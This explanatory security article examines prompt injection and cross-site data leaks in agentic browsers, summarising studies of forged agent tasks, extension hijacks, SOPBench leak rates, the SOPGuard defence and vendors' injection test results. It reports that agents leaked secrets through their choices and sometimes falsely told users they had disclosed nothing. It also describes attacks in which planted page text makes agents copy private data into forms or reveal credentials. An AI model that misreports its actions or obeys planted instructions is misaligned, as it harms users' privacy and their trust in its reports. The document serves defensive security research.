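Converting the input to a simpler form doesn't help much either, because a summary can pass on a planted instruction just as BlastDoor would. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* rules out using models to sanitise data and tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. Zverev and colleagues built their worst-case test on the same assumption. Such assumptions are ordinary practice for Chromium's engineers,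 whose security rules also include "Always assume a compromised renderer", though this one may look extreme for a well-trained model.

### Where an agent differs from a page

The browser process can enforce its limits by checking only which site a requesting process belongs to and what that process has requested. It doesn't have to interpret what the page is meant to do. A harness can check a model's proposed actions in the same way. Google says it is extending site isolation and the same-origin policy to Chrome's agent through a mechanism called Origin Sets.

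The Chrome team's approach to performance overhead is also worth copying. The team measured the overhead on real users, published the results and decided that about a tenth more memory was acceptable. It will be harder to persuade users to accept limits on agents, though, because a user is more likely to notice an unfinished task than some extra memory use.

Site isolation doesn't fully carry over from browsers to agents. It is practical in browsers because pages from different sites seldom need to read each other's private data, and when they do exchange something, they use narrow channels that the browser controls. An agent that compares earbuds in three shops and emails the results has to move content from site to site. Banning this completely would be secure, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

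The second problem is tracing an action to the site that prompted it. When a page process requests a cookie, the browser process can look up which site that process is locked to. But a model that has read pages from three shops and a mailbox holds them all in one context, and nothing records which page prompted its next click. Developers could give each site its own copy of the model, but whatever component combined the results would still be exposed to all the sites.

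As a result, an agent can defeat the purpose of site isolation without breaking any of its rules. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI tools that search Chromium for flaws, defines a cross-site bug as one that lets an origin read another origin's data or run code there. If a misled agent reads an email and types its contents into a form on an attacker's site, the attacker gets the data. Chromium's process locks don't block this, because each page process has received only what its own site sent or what the agent typed into it as the user.

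Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports leaks between sites in several agentic browsers and compares them to types of attack that web developers spent years learning to prevent. The security firm blames inadequate isolation and says agentic browsers are "essentially starting the security journey over again".

### When the page process is already compromised

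An agent can also weaken the protection browsers already had. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and colleagues studied two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions, ranging from page summarisers to agents that click and type. They assumed the attacker controlled one page process, as Chromium's designers do. This assumption is realistic because, by their count, researchers disclosed a Chrome flaw that allowed such a takeover at least once every two months on average between 2023 and 2025.

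These products sensibly run the agent outside the page processes. The user types a task into a side panel, and a separate trusted process sends it to the model. But an extension also needs a script inside each page to read the page and act on it. This script shares a process with the page and exchanges messages with the agent through a channel in the browser, so an attacker who takes over the page process can use that channel.

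Lee and colleagues found that the attacker could send the agent a task that appeared to come from the user. Eight of the nine products accepted it, because they never checked where tasks came from. On three of them (Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS), the attacker could click, type and navigate on other sites. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a paper in the user's account on a test copy of a conference submission site and sent the paper's abstract to the attacker.

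No amount of training to resist planted instructions would stop this attack, because the model correctly carries out what appears to be a task from its user and cannot detect that the user never typed it.

The attacker could also read the user's stored API key, which grants access to a paid AI service, in seven of the products and the stored chat history in five. In an ordinary browser, an attacker who has taken over a page process still needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and reach other sites. These agents remove the need for that second flaw because the agent will visit other sites for the attacker.

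The researchers ran the attacks on an older version of Chromium with known flaws. Their results therefore show how much damage a compromised page process can do, but are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could compromise an up-to-date browser.

WebPilot was the only product to resist the forged tasks, because it summarises particular pages and cannot control websites. It still leaked its API key and chat history.

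### Four recommended fixes

Lee and colleagues recommend that an agent accept tasks only from the panel where the user types. This check takes only a few lines of code, and it is reliable because the browser process labels each message with its sender's origin, using records that a compromised page process cannot alter. They also recommend barring page processes from the agent's storage and giving scripts in pages only the data they need. Sider, an extension with six million users, let those scripts read the API key just to check that a model was available. HARPA AI kept its data in storage that pages couldn't open, but provided a channel through which scripts in pages could request it.

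These three fixes are deterministic, but they would do nothing about a malicious review. For that, Lee and colleagues propose keeping page content away from the model that plans the task, and having another model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. They tested this on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of several kinds of website:

| Product | Attack success, before → after | Task completion, before → after |
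|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% → 0% | 20% → 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% → 0% | 27% → 29% |

On BrowserOS, hiding page content from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attempts, and the checking model caught the other 15. Nanobrowser already kept page content from its planner, so all of its improvement came from the checking model.

There is reason for some caution about the zeros. Each attack asked for only one action, a visit to an unrelated address, which is about the easiest deviation to spot. Lee and colleagues adapted the attacks to get past the products' existing defences but don't report adapting them to fool the checking model. That model reads the agent's stated reason for each action, and a malicious page can influence that reason. BrowserOS's loss of six points out of 20 is nearly a third of the tasks it used to finish, although Lee and colleagues call it modest. With only 100 tasks,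 chance could also explain the difference.

BrowserOS fixed the reported problems, while the other vendors had not yet replied when the paper was written. BrowserOS also moved its agent into a small server on the user's computer, but the new design was easier to attack. A malicious web page could send that server a forged task directly, without first exploiting a memory bug in the browser. Running an agent in a separate process offers little protection if that process accepts commands from any sender.

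### Extensions that give the orders

Commercial products had a related weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, a set of demonstrations by Gal Weizman of Forever Security. They showed that a single malicious browser extension could take control of AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension.

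In each product, a browser component can see and act on pages, while the model runs on the company's servers. The component takes commands from only one web page, which belongs to the company. This resembles the origin check that Lee and colleagues recommend. But browsers let extensions change web pages, so an extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from the correct address. A panel packaged inside the agent's own extension is a better source of commands than a web page because other extensions can't normally rewrite it.

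The malicious extension could direct the agent on every product except Chrome. On Chrome and Comet it could read files on the user's computer, and on Chrome it could also turn on the camera and microphone. The victim must have installed the extension first, and The Hacker News reports no real attacks. An extension with permission to change any page can already do a lot of damage in the user's accounts, so the more serious gain was access to things outside web pages, such as files. The severity scores fit this reading, since the Chrome flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw, which gave control of the agent but no access to files, was rated 4.2.

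Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has warned more generally that a privileged assistant may let attackers issue commands to the browser's core.

In a November follow-up, *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman examined Claude Dispatch, a feature that sends work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. An extension that could control the claude.ai website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even if the extension was installed on a different machine signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine by design. Chrome's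 sandbox would not protect the user there, because the agent runs outside it.

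## Do agentic browsers still keep websites apart?

The attacks by Lee and colleagues and by Weizman began with a compromised page process or a malicious extension. Most attackers have neither, but anyone can put text on a web page. The same-origin policy stops a page in an ordinary browser from reading other sites' data. Whether that data stays protected in an agentic browser depends on what the agent can read and what it can do afterwards. Two research groups tested this directly in 2026.

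### Seven products compared

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in late January and early February. They built simple test pages on two domains. One page stated that a fictional person named Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from the other domain, stated that Alice likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across origins. They ran similar tests on background tabs, hidden text and password boxes. When an agent failed or refused, they repeated the request at least three times in fresh chats.

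| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode |
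| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The risk comes from combining the abilities in the table. An agent that can read another site's frame and type into the current page can copy data from the frame to the page if it follows planted instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in such a product is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

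Firefox had the most restrictive design. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, the browser sends the model a prompt that contains the outer page's text but no indication that the page has frames, so no wording could make the model read one. The restriction in Atlas's ordinary mode seemed weaker. In early experiments the agent sometimes included a frame's content in its summaries, which suggests that the browser was passing the content to the model and the model was leaving it out the rest of the time.

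All the products could read pages as the signed-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

Chrome moved into the riskier group during the study. At first, Gemini could read frames but couldn't type into pages. In late January, Google introduced Auto Browse, which let it do both. Because a single update caused this change, the table describes the products only as they were in early 2026.

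### An attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame from another site, and asks for a summary. The agent follows instructions planted on the page to include the frame's content in the summary and enter the summary in a form on the page. The form submits automatically, sending the attacker content that the page's own scripts could not have read.

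The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because a malicious advert could use it against an honest site. Stealing from a frame is harder in practice, since sites with private content often refuse to load inside another site's frame or don't receive the user's cookies there.

Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini had the abilities the attack needs, but their models refused the simple instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner planted. The researchers didn't try to write more persuasive ones. Unlike the other two, Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In a demonstration, it followed an instruction from a frame and altered the page containing that frame, but only after the user confirmed.

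Chat memory can also carry information from one site to another. Near the end of the experiments, Comet answered a question about Alice by combining facts from pages it had visited earlier on both domains. A false statement on one site could enter a later answer in the same way, even if the site contained no planted instructions. For example, an agent that had read a phishing page might later give the user the phisher's phone number as the bank's.

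The researchers gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's objection had some basis because the planted text was simplified, but later tests with more realistic text also succeeded against Atlas.

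Trail of Bits had a similar experience with the agentic browsers it attacked. The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish, so Trail of Bits did not name the products. It also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. These delays make the attacks of Lee and colleagues more realistic, because those attacks require a flaw that lets a page take over its process.

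On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution most strongly against Claude for Chrome. They describe Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini as more powerful and riskier, and Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited and safer. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research, but the grouping follows directly from the test results. The paper goes further and recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

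### Measuring how often data crosses

Those tests showed which products could leak data between sites, but not how often they would. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SOPBench benchmark to measure this. Each test has a source page, which holds the user's private data, and a sink page on another origin, where the data might end up.

The source pages cover ten categories: online shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment and staff records, documents, health insurance and pharmacies. The sink pages imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Pairing each source category with each sink site gives 50 combinations. Most of the benchmark's pages are synthetic, to protect real people's data, but some are saved copies of real pages.

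Wang and colleagues distinguish passive violations, which happen with no attacker, from proactive ones, which an attacker induces through planted text.

In the passive tests, the sink page contained the source page in a frame. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. BrowserOS, the open-source agentic browser that Lee and colleagues also studied, copied private data into the sink page in every run, with all three models tested. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that summarises everything on the page is arguably doing what the user asked, and few sites with private data would load in such a frame. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted text.

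But they counted a violation only when the agent wrote the specified private data into the sink page. Agents can also reveal information through their choices. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a secret on one site and then complete a task on another. The user had told the agents not to give websites any personal details. In one scenario, the agent read a trade union's member list and learned that the user was an official there. It then had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or without naming any organisation. Agents that had read the list registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

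Across 20 scenarios and six models, agents carrying a secret revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely told the user it had disclosed nothing. No attacker was involved, and the browser enforced the same-origin policy throughout. The test sites always offered a revealing option for each possible secret, which many real sites would not, so the 61.1% figure doesn't estimate how common such leaks are in everyday use.

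### Leaks that an attacker induces

In SOPBench's proactive tests, the user first asks the agent to do something with private data on the source page, then gives it a harmless task on the sink page, such as replying to a post. The sink page contains a planted instruction to include a particular private detail from the source page. Wang and colleagues counted a violation only if what the agent wrote matched that detail exactly.

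They report a separate rate for each pairing of pages. These are approximate averages over the pairings, for attacks with hand-written text:

| Browser | Violation rate by model |
|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4 70%, GPT-5.4-mini 75%, o3 93% |
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4-mini 82%, o3 85%, GPT-5.4 94% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 57%, GPT-5.4-mini 76%, o3 83% |
| Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 61%, GPT-5.4 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67% |
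| Atlas | GPT-5.5 66% |

VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, while the other three are browsers that people can install. The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pairing only three times. That still gave about 150 runs for each model, enough to show that leaks were common but not to rank the models. Newer models may well resist these attacks better.

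The software around the model greatly affected how often it leaked. GPT-5.4 leaked in 94% of runs in SeeAct but 57% in BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues suggest that recent browsers have stronger safeguards, and note that BrowserOS's standing instructions include a warning about prompt injection. The warning may have helped, but the agent was still poorly protected, since it leaked in more than half of these tests.

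Leak rates also depended on the destination. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked in about 20% of runs on the Reddit pages and 98% on Google Forms. Comet and Atlas also leaked in nearly every run on Google Forms. This is probably because forms are meant to collect information, so a booking number field looks more ordinary there than a booking number does in a Reddit comment.

Attackers can also improve their text by trial and error. In a second set of tests, another AI model repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on which versions worked. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the attacks' average success rate on the Reddit pages rose from about 20% to 54%.

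These results answer much of what Roesner and Kohlbrenner left open. Comet resisted the one simple instruction they tried, but leaked data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs. The two studies used different routes, though. SOPBench's planted text targets data the agent retains from an earlier page, so refusing to read frames from other origins would not prevent the leak.

### SOPGuard

A browser could try to detect planted text and keep the agent away from it. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on the sink pages, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Detecting planted text would also not prevent passive violations.

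Their own remedy, SOPGuard, instead tracks where data came from. They built it into BrowserOS, where it works in four steps:

1. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores what it read in a database, labelled with the page's origin.
2. Whenever the agent produces new text from stored data, SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items it used. The new text receives the origins of all those items. An average of prices from three shops, for instance, carries three labels.
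3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels and compares them with the page's origin. If the text isn't in the database, it first works out the labels as in step 2.
4. If any label differs from the page's origin, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows the user a warning that names the origins involved. The text goes in only if the user approves.

SOPGuard interrupts the agent if any origin attached to the text differs from the destination page's origin. The fourth step relies on the fact that the original policy restricts what scripts do automatically but has never stopped people from copying and pasting between sites. Wang and colleagues therefore don't count a transfer as a violation once the user approves it.

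With SOPGuard, the violation rate on SOPBench fell to zero in both the passive and proactive tests. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of a violation, this means that no private data crossed between sites without the user's approval. The result doesn't show that users would refuse the transfers they should.

The second step is the weak point, because it depends on a model. SOPGuard could avoid this by labelling every new piece of text with every origin the agent has visited, but it would then interrupt many harmless actions. For example, an agent that had checked the user's bank balance would trigger a warning whenever it wrote anything on another site. Wang and colleagues therefore have the model judge which data it used. They compared its labels with those of human annotators, dividing the number of origins that both listed by the number that at least one listed. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged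 at least 0.955 out of 1 with data from up to ten origins, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

An attacker can target this step too, by planting text that also persuades the model that what it is about to type came from the current page. Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 of their cases. Hand-written versions had almost no effect. Versions optimised by trial and error raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. The comparison in the third step is ordinary code, but it can only check the labels it receives, so SOPGuard as a whole is a probabilistic defence.

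Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed origin if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more, because nobody can tell which page influenced the model. This could be a deterministic defence, since it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it would stop an agent from acting on anything after reading pages from two shops.

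SOPGuard's check is also limited to text that the agent types. In the trade union example, the agent reveals the user's affiliation by clicking an option that the event site wrote, so SOPGuard has no labelled text to compare. Trail of Bits' rule would block that click, but it would also block every harmless one.

### Are origins the right unit?

Even a perfect version of SOPGuard would enforce only a boundary between origins. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring this boundary is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

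SOPGuard's origin check is not sufficient because private data can leak within one site. If the malicious review on the earbuds page contains an instruction to post the user's card details in a public reply, SOPGuard lets the agent type them because the origins match. Trail of Bits demonstrated such a leak on Instagram, where a malicious direct message caused an agent to collect the names of the user's contacts or extracts from other messages. The agent could then send them to the attacker through Instagram chat. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard against a similar leak within a social network, and it stopped none of the 25 attempts.

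The rule is also unnecessary in some cases, because legitimate tasks often cross sites. If a user asks the agent to save prices from three shops in an online notebook, SOPGuard would interrupt to ask for approval of a transfer the user had already requested, and Trail of Bits' rule would prevent the agent from saving anything.

An origin can also be too narrow a boundary. Wang and colleagues treat www.example.com and example.com as different origins. If the shop runs its help desk on a separate subdomain, an agent that copies an order number into a complaint form there would trigger a warning, even though the shop already has the number. Chrome's site isolation avoids this problem by treating subdomains as one site, but an agent rule that did the same would miss leaks between subdomains.

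The main argument for an origin rule is that it needs no cooperation from websites. The browser already has the address of every page, so it could apply the rule across the whole web at once. Finer rules require information that only a site's operator has, such as which parts of the earbuds page customers wrote. Zverev and colleagues' own design relies on operators to label their pages, and it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public. A shop that forgot to label its reviews would leave its customers exposed to any malicious ones. Meng and colleagues' CELLMATE system also needs information from each site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that such policies burden web developers and have to be correct.

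That argument is stronger for some sites than for others. A bank's pages contain little text written by strangers, so most attackers would have to reach them through an agent that has read their text on another site. An origin rule addresses that route even if the bank does nothing. A mailbox is much harder to protect this way because strangers' messages share an origin with the user's private correspondence. A misled agent can send that correspondence to an attacker without leaving the site, by replying to an email.

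## How far can the model itself be trusted to ignore planted instructions?

An agent that always ignored instructions in strangers' emails would need few special rules for handling a mailbox. Developers have been training models to do that, and in their own tests the newest models rarely obey planted text. How much freedom an agent can safely have depends on whether those results hold for pages and attackers the developers haven't seen.

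### Training, marking and scanning

All the defences in this group make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, and developers usually combine them. The most basic is training, in which a developer puts known attacks into practice tasks and rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instructions. The model becomes good at resisting attacks like those in its training, but its response to a new kind of attack is hard to predict.

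Developers can also mark untrusted text before the model reads it. Microsoft combines its marking technique, spotlighting, with strengthened standing instructions and a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking gives the model a useful cue, but Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a text's style can outweigh its label.

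Finally, a developer can add classifiers, which are separate checks around the main model. Anthropic's "prompt injection probes" inspect what the agent has just read and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a second classifier, which blocks the agent's next action if it seems dangerous. Google's alignment critic is a comparable check on actions in Chrome.

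Checking the agent's actions covers some cases that scanning pages would miss, such as the innocuous-looking notes in Hossen's experiment. If the user asked for a summary, the check could still detect that giving a stranger access to the account was not part of the request.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Developers publish test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. The most detailed browser figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026). Anthropic built 110 test environments in which the agent was certain to encounter an attack written by professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them. The attacker had 10 attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Anthropic ran the tests once with its safeguards off and once in auto mode.

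| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

An earlier version of the test, which Anthropic reported with the release of Opus 5 in July, had 129 environments. With safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In auto mode, the rates were zero and 0.08%, respectively. The Opus 4.8 result is the best evidence that the safeguards work, because they cut successful attempts from roughly 400 to one. The Opus 5 result is weaker evidence because that model already resisted nearly all attempts without them.

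More capable models were not necessarily more resistant. In the July test with safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, followed planted instructions in 29.7% of attack attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a model from a cheaper line.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

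The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 1.4% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 was measured with its newest safeguards on. The rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 7.6% with the previous safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% for the model alone, 10.8% with the previous safeguards and 1.9% with the newest. So the early safeguards did little, and replacing them helped much more than moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

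The 2025 and 2026 results don't establish a trend, because the 2025 tests used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, while the 2026 tests used different attacks with 10. The attacks probably got better, which would explain why Opus 4.8 appears four times easier to fool than Opus 4.5.

### What the zeros leave open

Fable 5.1 in auto mode withstood all 1,100 attempts, ten in each of 110 environments. Attempts in the same environment weren't independent, so the estimate should be based on the number of environments. Zero successes in 110 environments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of similar ones. If all 1,100 attempts had been independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would have been about 0.27%.

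The bigger uncertainty is whether real attacks would resemble these. The red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models, so the results show that newer models and safeguards withstand attacks designed for an older model. An attacker working directly against Fable 5.1 in auto mode might succeed more often.

The table also omits a configuration that customers can use, because Anthropic gives no browser figures for the probes alone. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran these tests, always uses the probes but lets customers leave auto mode off. No customer has the configuration with safeguards off. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless actions auto mode blocked in these tests. That matters because some of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tried caught nearly every contaminated page only by flagging many clean ones.

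Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 worked against an older model that was answering in its place. Separate classifiers screen Fable 5.1's conversations for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content, and when one of them triggers, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. By these figures, attacks succeeded in under 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself and in roughly 17% of those passed to Opus 4.8. The safeguard against dangerous content had therefore made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic says that all the successes were in low-severity scenarios and that it is working to mitigate them.

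### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) instead tested published defences against attackers who studied each one and adapted. These attackers defeated defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. Anthropic cites the paper and warns that a fixed set of attacks can create "a false sense of security".

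Anthropic's own tests of coding agents show that a model that resists one attacker can fail against a stronger one. The tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which improves its attacks through search, trial and error, and human advice. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. In September, the new version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

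The probes lowered that 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in all 40. Fable 5.1 did better, at 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them, but attacks still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios with probes. A classifier that stops four out of five attacks is useful, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can try 200 times.

These rates exaggerate the danger in some respects. Gray Swan had optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Older models also answered some of the requests, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

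That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity classifier may also have diverted the most dangerous requests, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

Results for browsing may differ from those for coding. In tests where agents operated a graphical desktop, which is closer to using a browser, Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. But Anthropic reports results for the stronger version of Shade only for coding, so it is unclear how well a comparable attacker would do against a browsing agent.

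### Other developers' models

Comparisons between companies are harder to find. VentureBeat compared what the main developers had published by spring 2026. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had published injection tests covering only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Both companies have released newer models since.

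Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. With several AI developers and two government bodies, one British and one American, it turned the best attacks into a benchmark for comparing models. The September version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical desktops, but it has no separate browser category. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the success rate was between 24% and 53%. In the July version, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

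Anthropic published these comparisons, but Gray Swan ran the September tests. It tested Claude without injection-specific safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. Fable 5.1 did worse than its average on graphical desktops, where its rate was 4.1%.

The benchmark also goes out of date quickly. Between July and September, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from newer competitions, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

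The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about the July results, but demonstrations by outside researchers are less encouraging. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack in which the security firm LayerX persuaded agents that they were playing a game where the usual rules didn't apply. All six agentic browsers and plugins that LayerX tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, then copied out login credentials from a test account. OpenAI fixed the problem. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX said the fix failed.

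LayerX's work appeared in June, before Opus 5, so it doesn't contradict the zeros. Zenity's demonstration against Claude in Chrome came in August, after Anthropic had published the first zeros, but Zenity may have used an older model or lighter settings. Still, a determined researcher needs only one attack that works, whereas a benchmark measures the average over known attacks.

### Many hostile pages

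Even if each hostile page is unlikely to mislead an agent, the risk grows with the number of hostile pages it visits. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* hostile pages misleads the agent, where *p* is the chance for a single page. If *p* is 1%, the chance over 100 hostile pages is again about 63%. Even if *p* is 0.27%, which Fable 5.1's clean result in auto mode cannot rule out, the chance is about 24%.

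The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. Several published tests can be used to check this for repeated attempts. Two of them cover older Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's 2025 results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports desktop results for Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The figures below are for models without additional injection safeguards, though those for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may include some.

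| Test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

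The formula overestimates the risk every time, sometimes by more than double, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Its average success rate would be 1%, and trying it 100 times in every scenario would still succeed only in that one.

This is less comforting for a user whose agent reads 100 unrelated hostile pages, because each page is a new scenario and the 63% may be about right. But real hostile pages are often similar, because attackers copy what works. If the same text appears on 100 pages, the agent will probably either resist it on nearly all of them or follow it early on.

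Many users run copies of the same model, so their risks are linked. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the outcomes were independent, a 1% success rate would mean about ten hijacked agents. In practice, the attacker might hijack none or several hundred.

### How many pages are hostile?

Test environments always contain an attack, whereas most web pages don't. If a share *h* of the pages an agent reads are hostile, and each hostile page's attack works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* pages is 1 − (1 − *hp*)ⁿ. As an invented example, suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, each hostile page's attack works 1% of the time, and an agent reads 10,000 pages in a year. Its user has about a 1% chance of being hit that year. One person may accept that risk, but a million such users would include around 10,000 victims.

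The true share is hard to estimate and must vary widely between tasks. An agent that reads the documentation of a well-run software project may never meet planted text. One that works through a public inbox reads whatever strangers send it, so an attacker can raise *h* for a particular user with almost no effort.

Incident reports don't settle the question either. Kim and colleagues write that attackers are already exploiting web agents to get into people's bank accounts, but they give this as an example, not an estimate of how often it happens. Many of the best-known cases, such as EchoLeak and PleaseFix, are researchers' demonstrations. A lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, since victims may not notice an attack.

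### Raising the attacker's costs

Developers don't generally claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers argue that models' resistance keeps improving and that each extra check makes an attack harder. The drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 on the same test supports the claim about resistance.

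Anthropic argues that the probes and the action classifier work at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. If each missed one attack in ten, only one in 100 would get through, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes may well be related, because a remark that sounds like a normal part of the user's task could both get past the probes and make the resulting action look legitimate to the classifier.

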